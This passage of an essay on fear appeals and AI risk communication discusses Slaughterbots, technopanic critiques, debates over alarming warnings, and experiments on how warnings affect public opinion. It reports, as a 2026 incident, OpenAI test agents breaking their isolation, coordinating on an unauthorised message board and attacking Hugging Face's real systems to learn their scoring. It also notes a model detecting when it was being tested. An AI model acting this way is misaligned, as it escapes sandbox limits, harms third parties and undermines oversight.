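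A speaker who supplies the picture has more control over what the audience feels. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what the manipulator thinks they should be. Iago, for example, makes Othello jealous while knowing that the jealousy has no basis. By this standard, a speaker who believes a danger is real and tries to make people as afraid as it merits is not manipulating them.

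Sincerity isn't enough, because a speaker can produce the right amount of fear in the wrong way. Srinivasan's condition that people be angry *because of* the wrong helps explain why. Suppose an honest campaigner plays tense music over her film about the dam, and the audience becomes as afraid as it should be. If the same music would have made them as afraid of a harmless pond, they are responding to the music rather than the danger. Likewise, a picture of a blocked drain on a cigarette packet might make smokers as uncomfortable as a picture of a diseased lung, but only the lung shows them part of what they have to fear.

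A speaker can therefore describe how floodwater fills a house, introduce a survivor, or ask people to imagine their own street, because these help them grasp a harm that seems abstract as a number. She should also say how likely the flood is, because a survivor's story can't show that. The fear she raises should depend on the facts, so that it fades if people hear that engineers have repaired the dam.

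It is a good sign if the speaker can be open about her method. Harold Urey told his readers that he wanted to frighten them, so they could allow for it. Jonas, however, in the same book in which he recommended fear, wondered whether governments might one day need a "noble lie" (Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good) to make people accept the sacrifices that would save the planet. Such a lie would stop working as soon as a government admitted to it, and citizens who believed it could not judge whether the sacrifices were worth making.

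Exaggeration is a more common temptation. Suppose the chance of a flood tonight is 10 percent, and the mayor knows that people in her town feel about half as much fear as they should. If she tells them the chance is 20 percent, they may end up as afraid as a 10 percent chance merits. But they will also use her figure to decide what to do. One resident looks after a bedridden father who could die if he is moved, so leaving is worthwhile only if the chance of a flood is above 15 percent. The resident would stay if given the true figure, but moves him because of the mayor's exaggeration.

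## The dispute over alarming warnings about AI

The mayor's exaggeration is easy to spot because the example gives the true chance of a flood. People arguing about AI have no agreed figure to check a warning against, so a disagreement about the danger easily turns into a complaint about how someone described it. The two are easier to separate in a dispute over a short film about armed drones, because the film's critics and defenders made factual claims that later events have partly tested.

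### *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, released an eight-minute film called *Slaughterbots*. In it, a chief executive shows an audience his company's new product, a drone small enough to sit in his palm. The drone recognises faces and carries an explosive charge that blows open a dummy's skull. He says that $25 million will buy enough of them to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to kill student activists and senators from one party. At the end Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, tells viewers that the film only combines and shrinks technologies that already exist.

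Campaigners showed the film that month at a United Nations meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. By the end of 2018 the film had more than 70 million views, according to *Drone Swarms*, a study that the US government published.

Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he wanted a film because officials kept misunderstanding him. A senior Defense Department official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films. Russell was instead worried that a few people could launch as many of these weapons as they liked. He hoped a video would make this clear, so he meant the film to inform people, but also to disturb them.

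Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, replied that December. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where he works, he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He accepted that people could build the drones, but disputed four other assumptions he thought the film made: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise huge coordinated attacks. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an essay hostile to the film, quotes all four in full.

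Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reproduces much of their reply. They argued that an attack with 10,000 drones needs an army if every drone needs a pilot, but only a handful of people if software does the flying. They noted that one small armed drone, the Switchblade, was already in mass production, and that three American fighter jets had released 103 unarmed micro-drones in a 2016 test. They expected autonomous drones to cost less than AK-47 rifles. The computer-security researcher Nicholas Weaver (2017), in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, had estimated that each drone would cost about $200 to manufacture. At that price, the film's $25 million order would buy 125,000.

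Scharre wrote that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the drones. In the film, larger drones blast holes in walls to let the small ones through, but he thought several layers of defence would deal with that. Russell and his colleagues recalled the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Few people have had a stronger motive to find a defence, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective. Weaver added that police, unlike an army, can hardly fire lasers and bullets at a swarm over a crowded street, and that almost nobody was working on cheap defences for civilians.

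The two sides also disagreed about a ban. Scharre thought that hobby drones and the necessary software were already too common for a treaty to stop terrorists from making crude weapons. He doubted that a ban would even cover the drones in the film, since they pick out their victims quite precisely. Russell compared a ban with the Chemical Weapons Convention. He told Crowder that anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons online, but that nobody mass-produces them because of the treaty. He thought a ban on drone weapons would only have to prevent mass production, since a group with a few dozen drones could pilot them by hand. Weaver accepted the film's warning but agreed with Scharre that nobody could prevent the danger, so he wanted governments to fund research on defences.

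Scharre replied again in February 2018. He observed that he and Russell's group largely agreed about what the technology could do but disagreed about how armies, terrorists and governments would respond to it, a question on which knowing how to build a drone is little help.

Critics also objected to the film's form. Scharre thought its polish helped "to gloss over its leaps of logic", and an article from *The Conversation*, reprinted by Portside (2017), warned that the film risked causing panic and distress. The objection is partly fair. Only the salesman in the film says that nothing can stop the drones. When Crowder asked whether this was true, Russell answered, "Well, of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?", then added that he knew of no effective countermeasure himself. Viewers can't ask that question, and would be just as frightened if nets worked perfectly. But chicken wire is also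 a vivid image, and it reassures people as quickly as the exploding dummy frightens them, with about as much evidence.

### What has happened with such weapons since

Nets now criss-cross the front line in Ukraine to protect soldiers and civilians from drones, so Scharre was right that a simple barrier is useful, but nets are far from a complete defence. The Straits Times' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) gives UN figures showing that short-range drones killed 418 civilians in Ukraine in the first half of 2026, up from 218 in the same months of 2025.

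Most of these drones had human pilots. Russia and Ukraine have deployed millions of drones, and those with autonomous functions seem to be a small percentage, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). Armies have therefore used drones on an enormous scale without much autonomy, which one would not expect from Russell's argument. His argument still applies to a small group that can't train thousands of pilots.

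Autonomous weapons have also arrived, though slowly. Ukrainian analysts who took apart a Russian drone called the V2U found a computer that could choose targets by itself, and versions recovered in late 2025 had no radio link for an operator. In July 2026 a different drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. People had chosen the petrol station as the target, and the drone's software chose the exact point to hit. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he expects large swarms of cooperating drones over the next several decades.

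Autonomous weapons have progressed faster than the proposed ban on them. In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years working out an international instrument on these weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The month before, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate one. Tegmark complained that governments had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". The film's huge audience could do little about this, because the talks work by consensus, so any one country can block them (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). In 2017, Russell himself had put the chance of a ban within ten years at below 50%.

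### Technopanic

Scharre and Russell could argue about nets and prices because the drones' parts already existed. Many of the most alarming warnings about AI concern systems that nobody has built yet, so critics have less to check and pay more attention to how the warnings sound.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, describe the public debate since 2022 as a "technopanic", which they define as an intense response by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology. They say its signs include religious language about godlike machines and the end of the world, allusions to films such as *The Terminator* alongside sympathy for violent resistance, calls for sweeping state control, and silence about what the proposed measures would cost.

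Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that panic is "necessary" because people can't deal with a threat to the whole species without getting worked up. Hoel was openly recommending panic as a means to action, whether or not the danger justifies that much fear.

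They accept that AI can do real harm and that many critics discuss it calmly. Their best argument is that extinction gets most of the attention while other risks get little, and that frightened politicians may pass strict rules that prevent useful inventions. A proposal to stop AI research is incomplete if it doesn't mention the medicines that research might produce. Ira Baldwin made the same objection to *Silent Spring*.

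Their definition of a technopanic, however, would include an intense response to a real catastrophe, because it doesn't require the response to be mistaken or excessive. Most of the signs on the list also don't distinguish false warnings from true ones. If an AI system really were about to escape human control, an accurate warning might sound apocalyptic and include a call for drastic laws.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also use the word "panic" for warnings that show hardly any signs of it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention gods or robots and proposes no law, but Weiss-Blatt and colleagues write that it "raised the rhetorical panic level". Its wording is about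 as plain as a sentence on extinction can be, so their objection must be to its content, and to defend that objection they would need to show that the risk is small.

### "Appropriate fear" and its critics

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in October 2025. He recalled seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. He wrote that when people turn on the light to look at today's AI systems, they find real creatures. As evidence, he cited signs that Anthropic's newest model sometimes recognised when researchers were testing it. He wanted the public to press AI companies, including his own, to share more of what they know.

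David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests, here by imposing rules that rich companies can afford to follow but new ones can't. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state laws that was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the Californian law his company had supported exempted developers with annual revenue below $500 million.

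Clark called his fear appropriate, claiming that it fits the danger. Sacks's reply addressed the fear's purpose and effects. He could be right about both, and Clark could still be right to be afraid. Questioning Clark's metaphor would have been more relevant. A program that can detect when it is being tested is strange and worth investigating, but "creature" suggests something with wants of its own, which the evidence doesn't establish. The metaphor also makes anyone who doubts that the program is a creature sound like a child who won't look.

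Other critics are alarmed about a different danger. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months. In an essay that month, he wrote that he was less worried in the near term about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, than about mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used. By his account, people who fear only superintelligence overlook a danger they already face.

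In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball blames the AI industry for the alarm about AI. He argues that companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that journalists accept warnings from the people who build AI because "surely they know best". He describes an interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* in which the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called an estimate of more than 10 percent for human extinction within a decade "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god."

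Ball is right that the presenter should have asked how anyone could arrive at such a number. An engineer who trains AI models knows things about them that outsiders don't, but forecasting human extinction also requires knowledge of biology, war and politics. Ball also says that the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities. If so, it can't show whether 10 percent is too high. A self-serving story can contain an accurate figure, and viewers presumably wanted to know whether this one did.

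An October 2026 Bloomberg editorial, which The Korea Times ran as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, does address the size of the danger. It points out that several large assessments, including the International AI Safety Report, found no consensus among experts that extinction is likely. It adds that recent incidents in which AI systems went "rogue" resulted more from poor oversight and engineering than from mysterious new abilities, and that known security practices could have limited them.

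A lack of consensus doesn't make the risk negligible. If one expert in five puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and the other four put it at zero, a reader who trusts them all equally should put it at 2 percent, which is a high chance of everyone dying. The editorial's argument about engineering is better, because it suggests a remedy. But engineering failures, such as badly designed valves, also kill people, and companies that didn't use known safeguards in 2026 may not use them in 2027.

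The policies proposed in the editorial imply that AI warrants concern. It asks Congress to require AI companies to report dangerous abilities and accidents confidentially, to settle who pays when their models harm third parties, and to fund tests of high-risk systems. Many people who issue alarming warnings want the same laws.

### The case for plain speech

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares (2025), argues that people who believe AI may kill everyone should say so plainly and without embarrassment. He uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which a speaker can do while being polite and inviting disagreement.

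He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

Soares also argues that a politician who hears that AI could kill everyone, and then reads a bill that only requires annual safety reports, may well suspect that the bill's supporters are hiding their real purpose. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies file such reports. Legislators weakened it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who had helped to draft it concluded that a milder bill might have passed, but Soares thought it had been too mild already. He admitted that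 both of them could fit the veto into what they already believed, so it did not show who was right.

His other evidence is the praise he received for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Five of about seven national-security professionals he approached praised it strongly. Most of the people he asked who work in AI declined to comment, as did most of the elected officials. The praise suggests that blunt claims do not put off every serious reader, but people can admire a book's frankness without forming more accurate beliefs.

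Soares is more convincing when he says that understatement can mislead. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the main danger, but tells a senator only about terrorists with bioweapons, gives the senator a false idea of what she believes. British ministers did something similar when they said that beef was safe. Soares's test is whether a speaker has named what she thinks is the key issue, not whether she has caused as much concern as she can. If Schneider's scientist applied that test honestly, she could not hide either her doubts or her fears.

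Readers of the essay raised good objections. One agreed about speaking confidently but did not accept the claim in the book's title, and suggested that people find a position they can defend and state that. Another found it annoying when people treat a disputed claim as obvious, because listeners then feel they can't ask why they should believe it. Soares had said that hardly anyone who has studied the question thinks the danger is really small. In response, a third reader named a researcher who had put it at about 1 percent.

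A sincere speaker can still be wrong. Paul Ehrlich was sincere about the coming famines, and his certainty led him to recommend cutting off food aid. The warning that "everyone dies" is stated with equal certainty. Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres could itself start a nuclear war. It might be defensible if the alternative were certain extinction, but it would be much harder to justify if the risk were 5 percent.

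Yudkowsky and Soares reject panic, however. In "Are you saying we should panic?", a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that panic did not get the world through the Second World War or the Cold War. They ask officials for "level heads, and mature communication", and say that violence would only make international agreement harder. They rightly see no conflict between holding extreme beliefs about a danger and responding to it calmly.

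PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, instead advises its members to show that they are worried and angry. Its *Communication Strategy* says that "seeing emotions gives others the permission to feel emotions", but it also tells members to stress uncertainty, avoid rumours and never say that AI *will* take over. It tells them to offer hope too, because people who despair do nothing. That is sensible if Witte was right that frightened people need to believe in a remedy.

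PauseAI does not consistently follow its own advice about uncertainty. The "narratives that we push" include the claims that AI models are "digital brains", a contested analogy, and that the contest is "humanity vs AI". A member who repeats these lines with visible anger may make listeners angry at a machine that has not wronged them, and may seem more certain than the group says anybody can be.

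### Severity without volume

Some prominent scientists and journalists take the danger seriously but dislike the alarming rhetoric about it. At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, a reporter asked members of the International Scientific Panel on AI, an independent body that advises the United Nations, about recent statements that AI could kill everyone. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports their answers.

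Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, complained that people describe AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, wanted to separate what scientists know from their plausible extrapolations, which they disagree about. He saw little point in shouting about the danger, because "someone else can also shout very loudly".

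Bengio was himself warning about AI. In 2023 he had signed both the call for a six-month pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction, and in New York he asked for a discussion that included "the severity of the risks". His point about shouting is that people can be just as loud when they are wrong as when they are right, so listeners learn nothing from the loudness. If listeners respond to it anyway, both sides have a reason to get louder. A number or a documented incident is harder to match, because somebody can check it.

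The weakness of this position is that people may ignore restrained warnings. Climate scientists followed much the same rules, and in 2007 their careful wording about the ice sheets led many reporters to conclude that the danger had shrunk. Diplomats have to read a UN panel's reports, but campaigners trying to reach the general public have no guaranteed audience.

### Two alarms in one autumn

Two alarming pieces of news about AI appeared within about two weeks of each other in 2026. One was mostly fact and the other mostly judgement.

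On 26 August, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published a short investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR reported that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's real systems. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

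In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". He added that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. Hinton later discussed this estimate on *Newsnight*.

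METR's report is alarming despite its calm style. It uses no music or metaphor, so readers who felt uneasy were reacting to what the agents had done. Even the Bloomberg editorial against panic called such incidents "unsettling". This counts against the view that calm language produces calm readers. The report is an even clearer case than the button battery example, because a sentence about a child's injuries describes something horrible, whereas METR was describing computer programs passing messages.

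The report provides much less evidence about extinction. To conclude from 700 agents attacking a website that AI will kill everyone, a reader has to assume that later systems will be far more capable, that they will pursue goals nobody gave them, and that people will fail to stop them. The break-in is some evidence for the second assumption and a little for the third. It is also evidence of careless engineering, as the editorial argued. The two interpretations are compatible, because the agents did something OpenAI had not intended and better isolation would have prevented it.

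Coxon raised the prospect of extinction without describing the steps that would lead to it. His best-known sentence is a claim about what his colleagues believe, which a survey could check. The word "could" is also vague, since it covers a chance of one in a million as well as one in two. The Bloomberg editorial then presented his description of other people's beliefs as his own forecast, reporting that a former researcher had warned that AI "could kill us all". Hubinger's figure is more useful because readers know roughly what he is claiming and can ask him for his reasons.

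If many of the people who work on a technology are afraid of it, their testimony is still a reason for outsiders to take the danger more seriously. The strength of that reason depends on how they came to be afraid. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company, which has recruited people who worry about AI since it was founded, so their agreement counts as closer to one independent opinion than two. Ball points out that their claims had appeared in books since at least 2014. That makes the intensity of the reaction surprising, but it doesn't show that the claims are wrong.

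Coxon also accused the companies of gambling with other people's lives, which gave his readers reason to be angry as well as afraid. Angry people tend to feel surer of their opinions. Someone who heard about AI only from Coxon that month might know whom to blame but have little idea what had happened. METR's report described what had happened without assigning blame, and its readers might wonder how much it mattered.

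### What a motive shows

Many critics are suspicious when AI companies describe their own products as dangerous. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues call this "AI Panic Marketing", in which a company tells the public it is building something godlike and then shows how much it spends on taming it. They quote François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, who said that "if you want people to think what you're working on is powerful", you should make them fear it. They also note that *The New York Times* published a profile of Anthropic's anxious employees on the day the company launched a new chatbot.

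A simple calculation shows how much such a motive matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is gravely dangerous. She expects a developer to issue a warning with 90 percent probability if the danger is real, and with 30 percent probability if it isn't. When the developer does issue one, her estimate should rise to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%.

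Then she learns that frightening talk attracts investors and decides that a developer would be 90 percent likely to issue a warning either way. The warning is therefore no longer evidence, so she should go back to 10 percent.

She should not lower her estimate below 10 percent, because exposing the motive removes a reason to believe in the danger without giving her a reason to disbelieve in it. A lower estimate would be justified only if developers of harmless systems were more likely to issue warnings than developers of dangerous ones. That could happen if companies with dangerous products kept quiet to avoid losing customers, as cigarette makers did for decades. But according to the marketing theory, fear brings AI companies customers, so its proponents can't easily explain why a company with a dangerous system would stay silent.

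The argument is strongest against an executive who speaks while launching a product, and weaker against Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon, who according to NDTV left Anthropic before his equity vested. Bloomberg's editorial mentions that Anthropic admitted to possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a regulatory filing. Companies list dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which is also a motive but has little to do with glamour. The attack on another company by 700 of OpenAI's agents is also not something a marketing department would have wanted.

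People who play down the danger also have interests. Barral works for a company that sells AI. Sacks was a technology venture capitalist before he joined the government, and two of the three critics who wrote about technopanic work for institutes that favour light regulation. If a motive were enough to dismiss a claim, readers would have to dismiss nearly everyone in the dispute, and would know no more about how dangerous AI is.

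A company's motive is a better guide to what it may leave out than to whether its warnings are true. It can describe only true dangers and still choose those that make it look powerful and responsible. Warning of extinction by a superintelligence is flattering because only a brilliant company could cause it, and the company can present itself as the best one to prevent it. Discussing a chatbot that gives bad medical advice is less flattering. This is the most useful part of Ball's and Marcus's arguments, because it gives readers a reason to ask about the dangers a company doesn't mention and to want outsiders such as METR to examine those it does.

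### When developers admit danger

Nathan Gardels, who edits the magazine *Noema*, has discussed whether admissions of danger make the public more anxious. They probably do for some people. An owner will worry more about her heater when its makers admit that the valve is faulty, but that is no objection to the admission if it is true.

The makers of the heater send owners a free valve along with the bad news, but an AI developer who says that its technology might kill everyone usually keeps building it. Its customers learn about the threat from the people best placed to remove it, who don't intend to stop. Reassurance would be dishonest if the developer believes what it says, but the admission alone frightens people without giving them anything they can do about the threat.

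Soares would count it as courageous, for example, for a developer to say that ideally every AI company would shut down, but that he is building superintelligence anyway because he thinks he will do it better than the next person. Such a statement may be honest, but it also gives listeners a reason to be angry with the developer, and they can do little with their anger or fear unless he adds what law or agreement would make him stop.

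## What experiments on AI warnings have found

Critics of warnings about AI often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, or frightens them without getting them to act. These are claims about the audience, so researchers can test them without knowing how dangerous AI is, by giving people a warning and asking what they think afterwards.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

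In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses such risks.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the "distraction hypothesis", their name for the idea that warnings about AI's existential risks draw attention away from the harm it already does. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to suit the results.

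Three groups of participants read five headlines with a few introductory lines, while a control group read nothing. One group's headlines warned of catastrophe, another's described present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's described benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

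| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Researchers who test many hypotheses will find some effects by chance. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for this, only the two effects on existential harm and the +0.18 effect in Study 1 were statistically significant. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance and did not appear again in the larger Study 3. People in Study 3 thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

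These results are evidence against the idea that readers who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. But participants can rate every danger highly, while newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. If talk of extinction takes up that space and time, readers' ratings won't show it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

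### Frightening, hopeful and gloomy articles

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger ran an early experiment on the tone of AI warnings. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One described only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

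The fear article raised people's sense of risk most. Of those who read it, 9 percent rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The effect would probably have been larger if readers had not found the article less credible than the others. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did.

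All three articles increased support for regulating AI. Support was highest among people who read the hopeful one, although the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. Roniger found that people who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation, so the hopeful article did not raise support by calming readers. It seems to have done well because readers found it credible and thought regulation would work, which fits the research on fear appeals and efficacy.

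Roniger wrote the articles herself and acknowledged that they differed in more than emotion. She also warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Her results are best treated as suggestions for later experiments.

In May 2024, researchers surveyed about 3,000 Americans to compare the effects of good and bad news about AI. Some read a mock news article on how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education, some read a gloomy article on the same subjects, and the rest read only a short definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the good news improved people's view of AI's future effects by 0.40 points, while the bad news worsened it by 0.80. The bad news also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the good news did not reduce it.

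The gloomy article also changed readers' views of science in general. They became less inclined to think that it overcomes problems and more inclined to think that it creates new ones. A small change of this kind could be reasonable, since AI is one example of a science that may create problems. But a single article on AI is little evidence about vaccines or bridges, and some of the change may come from a bad mood that affected how readers saw other subjects.

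In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a text's wording from that of its content. They edited neutral articles about AI into two versions, one that described the systems in human terms and one that did not. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Among the 718 readers analysed, the wording made little or no difference to most of their opinions. A single comparison of an AI system to a creature may therefore have less effect than critics fear, although people who hear such comparisons for years may respond differently.

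Another 97 people read what Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet, a set of excerpts from articles about catastrophic AI risks. These readers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong. The observed change in confidence was about 37 times more probable if the reading had an effect than if it had none.

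The results were inconclusive on whether people became more worried about humans losing control of AI, though one would expect such articles to affect this worry. People answered different questions about it before and after reading, which may have hidden an effect.

The Doomsday readers also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards. Critics say such language misleads people about what AI is. If they are right, the articles may have made readers' understanding of it less accurate while raising their concern.

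### A talk at Harvard

Headlines and short articles can present only a small part of the case for worrying about extinction. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. Audience questions followed.

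*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded.

The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the event's effect. The survey offered seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent and 60 to 80 percent, so the median could jump 20 points when a few people near the middle moved up one range. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

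People who had heard least about the subject changed their estimates most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all.

| Heard or read before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

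Newcomers moved further, which isn't surprising, since people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. But estimates before the event had no significant relation to how much people had heard, and afterwards the people who had heard least tended to give the highest estimates. If the arguments deserve the effect they had on newcomers, people who had heard them before should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers did.

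The effect of such a talk may fade, or people may lower their estimates again when they come across counterarguments. Or newcomers who choose to attend a lecture with this title may already be unusually worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may interpret human values better. But only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to support any explanation.

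Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in the result. The study had no control group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they were supposed to. The audience had also chosen to come. Even before the event, 93 percent agreed that AI extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll.

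Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, and confidence rose most among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about the subject. But a persuasive speaker can also make people more confident in false beliefs.

### Do warnings of extinction mobilise people?

At least some warnings of extinction increase concern, but a campaigner may care more about whether they get people to sign petitions or call their representatives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper, argues that such warnings don't get people to act, and offers three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves very fast seems unrealistic to them. And they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike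 anything in their lives. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

Its main evidence is a message test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the ones that would do most and least to make them act. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

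This method makes people choose between themes, so one has to come last even if all six would persuade them to act. Participants also had to predict their own behaviour, and people can misjudge how persuasive a message is, as they did with vivid messages.

The other experiments support part of the paper's argument. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. But the catastrophe headlines increased their concern, whereas one would expect no effect or a decrease if reminders of death made people dismiss a warning. Roniger's readers also said they were more likely to look for information and start conversations after reading either the fearful or the hopeful article. These were only intentions, so they can't show that warnings of extinction get people to act. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among their outcomes, which is closer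 to a measure of action, but their article focuses on the ratings.

The paper also noted that online searches for "AI extinction" had remained rare despite years of prominent warnings. A different measure has since risen. The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants more people to know about AI's existential risk, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI without prompting rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in a 2026 survey. With samples of about 300, chance alone is unlikely to explain the latest rise. But the measure is rough, as the organisation says, and people can name AI without intending to do anything about it.

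The organisation suspects that part of the latest rise came from news of AI systems misbehaving in the summer of 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research consultancy Engagious, gives some evidence that such incidents matter. Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservatives and liberals. In July it told them that people should worry about catastrophic AI risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

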